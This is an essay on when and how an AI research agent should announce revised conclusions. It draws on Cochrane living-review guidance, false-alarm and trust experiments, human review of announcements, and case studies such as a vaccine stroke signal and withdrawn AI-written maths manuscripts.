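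The checklist also allows for changes that don't start with a new trial. One of its examples is a review of a malaria drug, whose authors analysed side effects in the existing trials in much more detail after the European Medicines Agency raised questions about the drug's safety. An agent that waited for new studies would have had no reason to re-examine the existing ones.

Cochrane's 2019 guidance for living reviews says that nobody has established numerical thresholds for how far an effect, or its precision, must change to warrant an update, and Cumpston and Flemyng still report no consensus. Cochrane suggests also considering whether the direction of the effect has changed, whether a serious side effect has appeared, and whether the rating has changed under GRADE, a widely used scale that rates the certainty of evidence from very low to high. Including certainty is sensible. In the hospital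 example, the agent's belief rose from 61% to 98% while the verdict stayed at "no clear benefit", and a doctor might well want to know that.

### How Cochrane handles new evidence

Cochrane's editors choose what to write in the "What's New" table according to whether the monthly search found no new evidence, evidence unlikely to matter, or evidence that probably does. Review authors can judge whether evidence matters either by predicting its effect or by adding it and rerunning the analysis. Prediction saves people a lot of work, but an agent can rerun an analysis with little effort and should normally do so, provided that it counts each rerun as a look at the data.

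Authors can call new evidence unimportant only if they set out their decision rules in advance and the editors approve the decision. The editors may also ask an outside reviewer. These checks guard against authors who would rather not redo their work, but they could still miss a gradual change, because several studies can each be too small to matter but change the conclusion together. If five studies each raise the agent's belief by five points, a belief of 60% becomes 85%. The agent should therefore test all its pending studies together each time it looks for new evidence.

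When new evidence probably matters, the warning in the table can name the studies that prompted it and give a date for the new version. Searches continue while that version is being prepared, so it may be incomplete when it appears. In one of Cochrane's model entries, the next version is due in July and includes studies found by 27 April, but searches up to 27 June have found two more that must be left for a later version.

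An early warning of this kind suits an agent that is fairly sure but not sure enough to announce. A "we are checking this" notice does less damage if it turns out to be wrong, so the cost rule allows it at a lower probability. Cochrane keeps old entries in a history section, so readers can see how often such warnings did not lead to a changed conclusion. But in 2019 it did not translate the entries, although it translated parts of its reviews into up to 15 languages. Someone reading a summary in Spanish could therefore miss a warning that the conclusion was in doubt.

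Cochrane's pilots posted a statement every month to tell readers about new evidence, according to *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*, an evaluation of pilot projects. Some other reviews gave daily updates on a study website or added a supplement to the online article every three to six months.

### Updating on an event or on a date

Cochrane prefers to publish a new version of a review whenever new evidence is likely to change the conclusions. If a team expects a large number of new studies, the guidance lets it update on fixed dates instead. The busiest of Cochrane's pilot reviews did so every four months.

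Event-triggered updates are faster than scheduled ones. With a four-month schedule, evidence that arrives at a random time waits two months on average, and up to four. That delay may be acceptable for a benefit that saves patients a few hours in hospital, but it isn't for a serious side effect.

With fixed dates, the agent tests the data 15 times in five years instead of 60. For an ordinary 5% test on a continuous measure, this reduces the chance of at least one false positive from about a third to a little under a quarter. More importantly, fixed dates prevent the part of accumulation bias that arises when a striking study prompts the analysis. An event-triggered agent needs a threshold that remains valid whenever it tests the data.

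If an event-triggered agent is working properly, no announcement means that it has found nothing important, whereas an agent that reports on fixed dates may have found something important and be waiting for the next date. Cochrane asks teams to decide in advance whether they will skip a scheduled update when the evidence hasn't changed, since each new version creates a new citation. A team that skips an update still has to record the latest search date, so that readers know the review hasn't been abandoned.

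Most agents should probably announce benefits and routine corrections on fixed dates, but report possible harm, retracted studies and errors in their own work immediately. They should define these exceptions in advance. Otherwise they could treat any exciting result as urgent, and the fixed dates would offer no protection.

The gap between Cochrane's data and its conclusions may soon widen. In November 2026, alongside the new Chapter 21 on living reviews, Cochrane announced that it is exploring ways for these reviews to publish their datasets more often. Anyone could then rerun the analysis between versions and reach a new conclusion before the review team does.

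### How closely living reviews follow the rules

In *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* (2023), Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues counted 97 living reviews on Covid-19. Many may not have needed to be living reviews. Cochrane recommends the approach only if the question is a priority for decision-makers, the existing evidence leaves important uncertainty, and new studies are likely to change the conclusions. These criteria test for materiality before monitoring begins, because a question that fails any of them is unlikely to produce a change worth announcing.

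In *Compliance with existing standards* (2026), Golob, Leinberger-Jabari and colleagues checked all 23 living reviews that Cochrane had published by June 2022 and a random sample of 23 from elsewhere. They then looked at ten more reviews from 2025 and early January 2026.

| | Met all three criteria | Followed all the guidance on methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane, to June 2022 | 10 of 23 | 6 of 23 |
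| Others, to June 2022 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| Cochrane, 2025–26 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Others, 2025–26 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The recent figures look better, but five reviews in each group are too few to establish a trend. Golob and colleagues also counted only what each review explicitly reported, so a team that followed a rule without mentioning it would have been counted as not following it. The standards are Cochrane's, and teams elsewhere may not have known about them. Even so, fewer than half of Cochrane's own earlier living reviews clearly met its criteria for needing a living review.

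Their audience may also be smaller than the effort suggests. Clinical guidelines had cited only 10 of the 46 earlier reviews, according to PubMed. If guideline writers don't follow a review, a correct and timely announcement may never reach the doctors who would act on it.

Only one of the studies that Song and colleagues reviewed dealt with publishing updates, so AI tools have so far done little to help with this stage. The studies covered 34 tools and mostly measured how well the tools handled evidence. The tools found 96% of the relevant items on average in the nine studies that reported this figure. Precision, the share of flagged items that were relevant, ranged from 0.2% to 100%. At 0.2%, a person has to read 500 items to find a relevant one. That is tedious for a reviewer screening abstracts, but readers would soon stop opening announcements that were so rarely right.

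## How people respond to revisions and false alarms

A false alarm wastes readers' time, and it does far more harm if readers stop reading notices after a few wrong ones. Experiments support this concern for systems that sound alarms constantly, but the evidence on occasional public warnings conflicts. A correct reversal could do similar harm if readers conclude that the source is indecisive. Reversals do lower trust, though usually by less than being wrong does.

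### Crying wolf in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms by threatening volunteers with a painful electric shock and then cancelling it. When he threatened them again, they reacted with less fear. His 1984 book *Cry Wolf* treats this as a loss of credibility. But weaker fear doesn't show that people ignore the next warning, because a calmer person may still take shelter.

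Later experiments measured how people respond to alarms. Researchers separate compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (continuing with other work when it doesn't). In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed events should reduce only reliance.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students in four groups. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge. In 40 of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range (a failure) and the student had to press a key. One group had no alert, and another had a spoken alert that was always right. The third group's alert caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alert never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which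 kind of error to expect.

| Alert | Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) | Seconds to respond to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 |
| Always right | 3.20 | 0.42 |
| Misses failures | 2.61 | 0.88 |
| Gives false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 |

The students with false alarms did worse than those with no alert. They still accepted 93% of correct alerts, but took about four times as long to respond to them as students whose alert was always right, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also steered worse while the alert was silent, so false alarms had reduced both their compliance and their reliance, while missed failures reduced only reliance.

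But that alert sounded in 72 of 80 trials, so glancing at the gauge in advance made some sense. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), a study of student pilots by Christopher Wickens and Angela Colcombe, found a different pattern. The pilots did a tracking task while an alerting system monitored for conflicts with other aircraft. As the system became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with it less but tracked better. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that a fairly high false-alarm rate can be justified because misses have serious consequences.

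The agent with 1,000 conclusions makes 16 correct announcements and 49 false ones, and misses four changes. Only about a quarter of its announcements are correct, but 931 of the 935 conclusions it leaves alone are still right. A sensible reader would doubt the announcements and keep trusting the other conclusions. If readers behave like Dixon's students, some will also start rechecking conclusions the agent never questioned, which is the work it was supposed to save them. It is hard to guess how many would, because the students heard 72 alerts in 40 minutes and a reader might get a few announcements a month.

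### Tornado warnings and medical reminders

Tornado warnings come at a pace closer to a research agent's. In 2008, 75% of the tornado warnings from the US National Weather Service were false alarms, according to figures Barnes cites.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. They estimated that a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, after controlling for other differences. Places with many false alarms could still differ in ways the model left out.

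Surveys give a less consistent picture. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But these people were no more likely than people elsewhere to think false alarms were common, which would be surprising if false alarms had discouraged them from acting. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reported four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act.

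Casualty figures are better evidence than people's accounts of what they did or would do, so the 2019 surveys don't refute the effect. But even the highest estimate from Simmons and Sutter is far below what we would expect if the public ignored warnings, even though three in four warnings are false. Taking shelter takes a family half an hour and might save their lives. A hospital that has to retrain its staff may become sceptical much sooner.

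In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of these overrides were probably right, since an alert can be correct in general but irrelevant to a particular patient. In a 2017 study of 112 primary-care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder during a visit. It also fell by 10% for every increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats.

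If the 30% drop compounds, five extra reminders would leave acceptance at 17% of its original level (0.7⁵). The study was observational, and visits with many reminders differ from those with few in other ways. But it suggests that sending many notices does harm even when every notice is correct, which is a reason not to announce trivial changes. This is also a drawback of publishing on fixed dates, since someone who follows 50 conclusions could get a dozen notices on the same morning. The agent should therefore put the most important ones first.

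### Forecasts that change

Readers usually learn of a research agent's false alarm when the agent withdraws it, so they see two contradictory announcements. They see the same thing if the first announcement was right and the fact later changed, so it matters how people react to inconsistency, whatever its cause.

Weather forecasters worry about this too. In October 2016, they warned western Washington State of a historic windstorm that Saturday. By late Friday the chance of an extreme event was falling, but they didn't immediately downgrade the forecast. The storm moved offshore, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) uses this case to introduce three experiments on whether consistency is worth protecting.

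Students at the University of Washington advised schools on whether to close for snow. For each decision, they saw Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts for Wednesday. They lost two points if they advised closing, and six if they advised staying open and at least six inches fell. They then learned how much snow had fallen and rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale.

| Average trust after the outcome | Experiment 1 (363 students) | Experiment 2 (162) | Experiment 3 (158) |
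|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast stayed the same and was right | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Forecast changed and was right | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Forecast stayed the same and was wrong | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Forecast changed and was wrong | 2.90 | 2.96 | 2.89 |

A forecast counted as accurate if Tuesday's figure matched the snowfall. In every experiment, inaccuracy reduced trust more than inconsistency did. The difference was smallest in the third experiment, which is also the fairest comparison because every change and every error was two inches and crossed the six-inch line. In that experiment, a forecaster who switched to the right answer scored only 0.10 higher on trust than one who kept the wrong answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The case for revising is therefore modest if only trust matters, but much stronger once one counts the schools that closed unnecessarily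 or opened in deep snow.

The students also made good use of the changes. A one-inch increase in Tuesday's forecast raised their own estimate by about 0.8 inches, while the same increase in Monday's raised it by at most 0.13 inches. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they decided to close 9% of the time if Monday's forecast had been the same and 23% of the time if it had been different. They seem to have read the change as a sign of uncertainty. A hospital that has seen a conclusion reversed might reasonably read the reversal the same way and wait before buying equipment.

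Students' trust showed little sign of declining as they saw repeated inconsistent forecasts from the same provider, although they saw each provider for only six rounds. The results are harder to apply to a research agent for two reasons. First, the students learned the outcome within moments, whereas a hospital may never find out whether a withdrawn conclusion was right. Second, the forecasts gave inches of snow rather than instructions. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that people may tolerate inconsistent advice less well, and a conclusion that something "works" is closer to advice than a forecast of "four inches" is.

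### Reversals of public advice

Most experiments on the many reversals of advice during the Covid-19 pandemic deal with one reversal or a short list. In April 2020, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey showed 1,900 Americans an official projection of deaths. Those who first read reminders that President Trump had earlier played down the virus revised their own estimates less in response to the projection and reported lower trust in the government. The experiment can't show whether they objected to the change of position or to the original position, which many already thought was wrong.

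In *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance*, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) tested how people respond to changed guidance without involving politicians. Participants read short passages on masks, distancing and how the virus spreads, which described the guidance as either consistent over time or changed. In the first study, with 300 people in Canada and the United States, those who read about changes rated public health authorities' expertise 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale and rated scientists 0.44 points lower.

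Everyone in the study had lived through the same real changes, so the experiment measured the effect of drawing attention to a reversal, which an announcement does and a silent edit avoids. An agent that aimed only to protect its reputation would therefore have a reason to edit silently. But its readers would then keep acting on the old conclusion, and those who later noticed the edit would have better reason to distrust the agent for hiding the change than for changing its conclusion.

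All the changes in these passages went from less caution to more. Gretton and colleagues raise the possibility, which they didn't test, that people may be more forgiving when an authority starts out cautious and then relaxes its advice. The hospital agent does this when it moves from "no clear benefit" to "works".

### Warning readers that a conclusion may change

Their second study, with 1,399 Americans, tested a remedy. Before the passages, half the participants read a 98-word message that explained that better evidence can replace the best evidence available today, and asked them to imagine having to give advice under those conditions.

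| Trustworthiness of public health authorities, out of 7 | Guidance described as consistent | Guidance described as changed |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 5.17 | 4.80 |
| Warning first | 4.98 | 5.08 |

The warning removed the penalty for changing the guidance, but when the guidance had stayed the same, it lowered ratings of the authorities' expertise from 5.30 to 5.01. For an agent with 1,000 conclusions, of which perhaps 20 will change, a standard disclaimer on every page could therefore lose more credibility than it saves. The warning is better placed on conclusions that rest on little evidence or await a large trial. In the experiment, the warning came from the researchers, and Gretton and colleagues point out that readers might treat the same words as an excuse if they came from whoever was changing the advice.

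An agent can give a more specific warning by stating how uncertain a conclusion is when first publishing it. In *When evidence changes* (2024), Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read a fictitious statement that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. One version expressed no uncertainty. Another said the finding was uncertain, and two more also gave a reason, either that the estimate was imprecise or that the data didn't yet cover all patients. Participants then learned that new data had shown a link. Trust fell less among those who had read about the uncertainty, and giving a reason did no apparent harm.

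Stating uncertainty at the start also seems to do little harm to trust. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 experiments and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the 28 found no effect. Most of the experiments used fictitious settings with no real communicator. Averages may also hide opposite reactions. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that people dislike hearing doubts about evidence that supports what they already believe, and welcome doubts about evidence that doesn't. A doctor who already favours the treatment may therefore resent a report that says it works but expresses doubt about the evidence.

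Results were less encouraging on a politically charged subject. Kreps and Kriner (2020) ran five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans on support for using Covid-19 models to guide policy. Emphasising the uncertainty in projections sometimes eroded trust. Playing it down could raise support in the short term, but later reversals could shrink that gain or reduce trust in science. As in the vaccine experiment, the benefit of admitting uncertainty came when the conclusion changed. For an agent that expects to revise some of its conclusions, that later benefit should usually matter more than the small early loss of trust.

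*Trusting an uncertain forecaster* (Lohre, 2015) reports two experiments on climate predictions in which people trusted an expert more if a revised range was narrower than the original than if it was wider. A confidence sequence helps because it starts wide and usually narrows as data arrive. But if a new trial contradicts the earlier ones, the range may have to widen to reflect the evidence, and some readers will take that as a sign of incompetence. The agent should widen it anyway and name the trial responsible.

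Only some of this work involves AI. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (2022), people worked with an artificial agent that gave them bad advice once. Before the error, stating uncertainty made almost no difference to trust in the agent. Immediately afterwards, people trusted the agent that had stated its uncertainty 0.43 points more than the one that had not, and a gap of 0.35 points remained at the end. An apology also affected how trust changed after the error. The sample was small and the agent made only one mistake, so the result is weak evidence of how a reader would respond after ten corrections. It is consistent with the vaccine experiment, which involved a health authority instead of an AI agent.

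### When a more accurate system makes its users worse off

People who use a system for long enough learn where it tends to go wrong. An update can make that knowledge useless even if it improves the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. The developer then replaces the AI with a version that is 98% accurate instead of 95%, but now makes its errors on elderly patients.

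To test this, they paid online workers to sort 150 objects with the help of an AI called Marvin. A worker could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no reward. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. After 75 objects, some workers got an updated version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time.

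Suppose a worker has learned Marvin's errors perfectly. Out of 100 objects, this worker accepts 80 and earns $3.20. The table shows the worker's earnings per 100 objects after the update.

| Where the new version errs | Worker keeps old habits | Worker has learned the new errors |
|---|---|---|
| Only on objects the old version also got wrong | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| Only on objects the old version got right | $0.20 | $3.40 |

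In the second row, the worker still accepts 80 answers, but 15 are now wrong, and the losses from those 15 cancel nearly all the gains. The real workers followed the same pattern. An update that introduced new kinds of error left workers with lower scores than those who got no update, while an update without new errors raised scores.

Ordinary training does not prevent an updated model from making errors that the old one didn't. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of simple models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, with far more data for the second model in each pair. The second model was always better overall, but it correctly predicted only 40–76% of the cases that the first had predicted correctly. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised this share, at first with little loss of accuracy.

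These models are very old by AI standards, but the argument doesn't depend on how capable a system is. Suppose the hospital's staff know that the agent miscounts transfers to rehabilitation wards, so they check those records by hand. A new model reads transfers correctly but sometimes mistakes a readmission for a first stay. Staff will keep checking the wrong records until someone tells them. A notice about a new model should therefore list the kinds of error that have gone and those that have appeared. Marvin's partners saw the correct answer after every object. Readers of a research agent don't get that feedback, so they may have less to unlearn but will take longer to discover the new errors.

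### Trust and warranted reliance

Most of the experiments on revisions asked people how much they trusted the source, but more trust isn't always better. Lim and colleagues found that people thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they are, and a reader who takes "no clear benefit" as proof that a treatment is useless trusts the agent too much. A revision that corrects such a belief helps the reader even though it lowers trust.

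In *One vs. Many* (2024), Yoonjoo Lee and colleagues had 252 people read AI-written passages that answered the same question. When the passages contradicted one another, readers thought less of the AI but understood the information better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 308 people AI answers to factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Both experiments showed people the contradictions all at once, so they provide only indirect evidence about corrections that arrive months later.

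How far a reader should rely on an announcement depends on how often announcements are right and what is at stake. Suppose checking a notice against the evidence takes an hour, and ignoring a real change wastes ten hours. The table compares three habits for an agent with 1,000 conclusions that detects 80% of real changes and gives false alarms for 5% of unchanged conclusions.

| Conclusions that have really changed | Notices (correct ones) | Check every notice | Ignore every notice | Check the same share as are correct |
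|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65 (16) | 65 hours | 160 hours | 137 hours |
| 5 | 54 (4) | 54 hours | 40 hours | 41 hours |

With 20 real changes, readers should check every notice even though three-quarters are false. With only five real changes, ignoring every notice is better, so a reader who does so after losing faith in the agent is behaving correctly. The last column shows what people often do. In 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found that about 90% of their participants responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected the alarms to be true. With 20 real changes, this is more than twice as bad as checking everything.

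Readers could avoid this mistake if each notice gave the probability that it was right. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had people decide whether to salt icy roads on the advice of a system with a fixed rate of false alarms. A slightly lower rate made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice or how well they decided. Adding the probability of freezing improved both. The hospital agent could likewise write "about a one in nine chance that this is real" in a safety warning and "about 85% likely" in an announcement of a benefit. Readers would then expect most safety warnings to be false alarms, so seeing several of them would give less reason to doubt the announcement of a benefit.

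## Who sets the threshold and checks the announcement

The people responsible for a research agent can't read everything it reads, so they rely on its announcements to learn which conclusions have changed. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides what they learn and when.

If the threshold is too high, people who rely on the agent keep reading outdated conclusions. In the hospital example, with a true rate of 60%, the betting agent needs about 15 months to reach €20 but about 34 months to reach €1,000, so managers would go on reading "no clear benefit" for another 19 months. If the threshold is too low, people get more notices than they can check. The agent with 1,000 conclusions makes 65 announcements in a round of tests, 49 of them false. Someone who has to approve every announcement may start approving them without reading.

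### How carefully people check

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. That can work for code that visibly breaks, but a wrong conclusion about hospital stays causes no visible failure.

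Qazi and colleagues measured the effect of wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, six cases each with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the rest. The trial was small, but it suggests that even a qualified reviewer will let some errors through.

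### Three ways to release an announcement

An agent can announce changes automatically, or a person can approve each announcement first. The agent can also publish a provisional notice immediately, which a person later confirms or withdraws.

| Arrangement | Delay | Work for reviewers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic announcement | Minutes | None before publication | Readers get every false alarm, and errors stand until someone complains |
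| Human approval first | The check plus any queue | About an hour per notice | The queue grows, or the reviewer approves without reading |
| Provisional notice | Minutes for the first notice, days or weeks for the second | The same check, plus a second notice | Readers miss the withdrawal, or nobody ever finishes the check |

The wait for review can be longer than it looks. If 65 notices arrive each month and the reviewer has time for 40, the backlog reaches 300 after a year, and a new notice then waits more than seven months.

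The best arrangement depends on what the agent is announcing. Suppose one notice in four is right, as in the example of 65. For a benefit, a false alarm causes a loss of 4 and a missed change a loss of 1. For a harm, a false alarm causes a loss of 1 and a missed change a loss of 10. Readers use each conclusion for 20 months, losses build up evenly, and a check takes one month. The careful reviewer makes no mistakes, while the careless one approves 93% of notices whether they are right or not.

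| | Average cost per notice of a benefit | Average cost per notice of a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, never checked | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Approval by a careful reviewer | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Approval by a careless reviewer | 2.82 | 0.99 |
| Provisional notice, then a careful check | 0.15 | 0.04 |

Careful approval works best for benefits, and provisional notices work best for harms. For harms, careless approval is worse than no approval, because it delays every real warning and blocks a few. The assumption that losses build up evenly can understate the losses from provisional notices of a benefit, since a hospital might buy equipment in the first week and be unable to return it.

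### Gravitational-wave alerts

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as the merger of two neutron stars. Any light from a merger can fade quickly, so the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA observatories send astronomers automatic alerts, usually within minutes. Each alert includes a false-alarm rate, which is how often detector noise alone would produce a candidate at least as strong. One way to estimate this rate is to shift one detector's data in time relative to another's, so that any match must be due to chance. After an alert goes out, scientists examine the data and confirm or retract the alert.

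In the observing run from April 2019 to March 2020, the threshold for mergers allowed about one false alarm every two months. At that rate, the observatories would have expected five or six false alarms over the run, but they retracted 24 of their 80 alerts. One retracted alert, from August 2019, had a stated false-alarm rate of about one in five billion years. Such a rate is accurate only if the model of the noise is, and detectors can malfunction in ways the model doesn't cover. An e-value has the same weakness, because it accounts for chance but not for the possibility that a paper was misread.

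Since 2023, the observatories have also published weaker candidates, marked as low-significance, with a false-alarm rate of up to about two a day, so astronomers can choose their own thresholds. This suits them because they can filter alerts by computer, a false alert wastes only some telescope time, and retractions arrive through the same channel as the alerts. But a hospital manager who reads about a new conclusion in a newsletter may never see its retraction.

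### The stroke signal of January 2023

The US Vaccine Safety Datalink holds health records for about 12.5 million people, and its analysts check them weekly for possible side effects. *COVID-19 mRNA bivalent booster vaccine safety* (Shimabukuro and Klein, 2023) describes how the Datalink monitored the updated Covid-19 boosters. For each stroke, analysts compared people in the first 21 days after their booster with similar people 22 to 42 days after theirs. A one-sided p-value below 0.01 counted as a signal.

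By 8 January 2023, the analysts had counted 130 strokes in the earlier period and 92 in the later one among people aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer's booster. After adjustment, the stroke rate in the earlier period was 1.47 times the rate in the later one (95% interval 1.11 to 1.95). The signal had lasted seven weeks, during which the ratio fell from 1.92 to 1.47.

One signal was weak evidence because the system was making so many other comparisons. *COVID-19 mRNA bivalent booster vaccine safety* (Shimabukuro, 2023) listed 23 outcomes under surveillance, which makes 92 comparisons across two vaccines and two adult age groups. If all 92 were independent and neither vaccine raised the risk of any outcome, the chance of at least one false signal in a single week would be about 60%. The real figure for one week was probably lower, since many of the outcomes are too rare to reach the threshold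 easily, but repeating the checks every week raises the overall chance of a false signal.

The analysts then compared boosted people with people who were eligible for the booster but hadn't had it. The boosted group's stroke rate was 1.07 times the other group's in the first 21 days and 0.76 times in days 22 to 42. The original ratio may therefore have been high because the later period had unusually few strokes.

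The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the US drug regulator, the FDA, announced the signal on 13 January. They had known since mid-December that the signal was persisting, according to the questions and answers they issued with the announcement, *CDC & FDA Identify Preliminary COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Signal* (2023). In the notice, CDC (2023) called it "very unlikely that the signal in VSD represents a true clinical risk" and recommended no change in vaccination. It also listed five other sources that had found no similar signal and gave the date of a public meeting about the data.

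But the notice gave no rate ratio, number of strokes or threshold, so readers couldn't judge how strong the signal was. Pink Sheet's *Reassuring Safety Inquiry But Botched Comms Leads To Mixed Headlines* argued that limited communication had made an apparent non-issue more controversial than necessary.

With data up to 4 February, the ratio was 1.36 and the p-value was 0.011, which narrowly missed the threshold. The change was small, and the lack of a similar signal elsewhere was better evidence that the vaccine was safe. Shimabukuro presented these figures on 24 February, but the update above the original notice in FDA (2023) is dated 31 May, more than four months after the announcement. The update says the evidence "does not support the existence of a safety issue".

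Later studies mostly agree. *Stroke Risk After COVID-19 Bivalent Vaccination Among US Older Adults* (2024) covered 5.4 million vaccinated people and found no significant increase in strokes overall in either period. Among those who got Pfizer's booster and a high-dose or adjuvanted flu vaccine on the same day, the rate of one kind of stroke was 20% higher in days 22 to 42, or about three extra cases per 100,000 doses. This doesn't confirm the January signal, because the first analysis had used those weeks as its lower-risk comparison.

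Xu, Sy and colleagues (2024), in *Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination*, studied 4,933 strokes and found no increase within 21 days of vaccination. But among people under 65 who had Pfizer's booster and a flu vaccine together, the rate was 2.13 times as high within 42 days. When the researchers read the 37 medical records behind that figure, 13 didn't describe a confirmed ischaemic stroke, the type under study. The recalculated ratio rose slightly to 2.34 but was no longer statistically significant. An agent that relied on the coded data alone would have announced a signal here too.

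### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with claimed progress on 372 open problems. It withdrew three the next day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI explained the gap in each withdrawn manuscript and revised 14 others, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

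The collection was closer to a large provisional notice than to a set of finished announcements. The release notes warned that results without computer-checkable proofs might contain errors and that some results had been checked more than others (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). But two months earlier, an OpenAI spokesperson had told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the correctness of other results (*OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026).

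The withdrawal rate of 0.4% (three of 722 manuscripts) isn't a useful estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have read the whole collection in a day. About 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which leaves almost 400 without it. At a week each, one specialist would need nearly eight years to check them. Even ordinary preprints that end in retraction stay up for a median of 29 days, according to a study reported by Science Chronicle (2025).

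A group of professional mathematicians objected that nobody in their field had asked for this work and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI. Whether or not a boycott is justified, provisional publication shifts much of the checking from the publisher to its readers. An operator who plans to publish an agent's conclusions this way should first arrange for someone to check them.

OpenAI handled the dependent papers well. When the first argument failed, it withdrew the two that relied on it at the same time.

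### What the operator stands to gain

Whoever runs the agent may want some changes announced and others hidden. A company that sells the hospital treatment could set a threshold of €20 for announcing that it works and €1,000 for announcing that it has stopped working. Each threshold could look reasonable alone, but with effects of equal size, the agent would take 15 months to announce the good news and 34 months to announce the bad news.

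Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, study a related problem in which a regulator charges a company an entry fee and offers rewards that depend on the evidence from its trials. The company knows more about its product than the regulator does and can stop the trials whenever it likes. The regulator wants companies with useless products to expect no profit, whatever stopping rule they use.

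Suppose the regulator pays only at the end. The expected reward for a useless product can't exceed the entry cost, no matter when the company stops, if and only if the reward divided by that cost is an e-process.

The regulator can also pay in stages, but it can't take money back if the evidence later weakens. If the product is useless, a payment of r for reaching an e-value of a has an expected value of at most r/a, by Ville's inequality. The bounds r/a for all the stages must add up to no more than the entry cost. If entry costs €1,000, the regulator could pay €1,600 at an e-value of 2, another €400 at 4 and another €800 at 8. The expected payments to a useless product would be at most €800, €100 and €100.

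Chugg and colleagues also asked how a company with a good product should bet. They simulated staged payments for a product that succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless one. A patient company using a single fixed bet earned at least 98% of the best possible reward. When rewards lost 10% of their value each round and the contract paid mostly at the highest level, two fixed-bet rules earned 63% and 87% of the best possible reward.

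The same arithmetic applies to an agent's operator. Suppose the operator spends €1,000 on monitoring a treatment and gains €50,000 in sales or publicity if the agent announces that the treatment works. With a threshold of 20, the agent has up to a 5% chance of announcing that a useless treatment works, which would earn the operator up to €2,500 on average. The operator could therefore profit by monitoring treatments it knows to be useless. A threshold of 50 removes that profit by lowering the chance to at most 2%, and 2% of €50,000 is only the €1,000 spent on monitoring. An operator with more to gain should therefore face a higher threshold for announcing that a treatment works.

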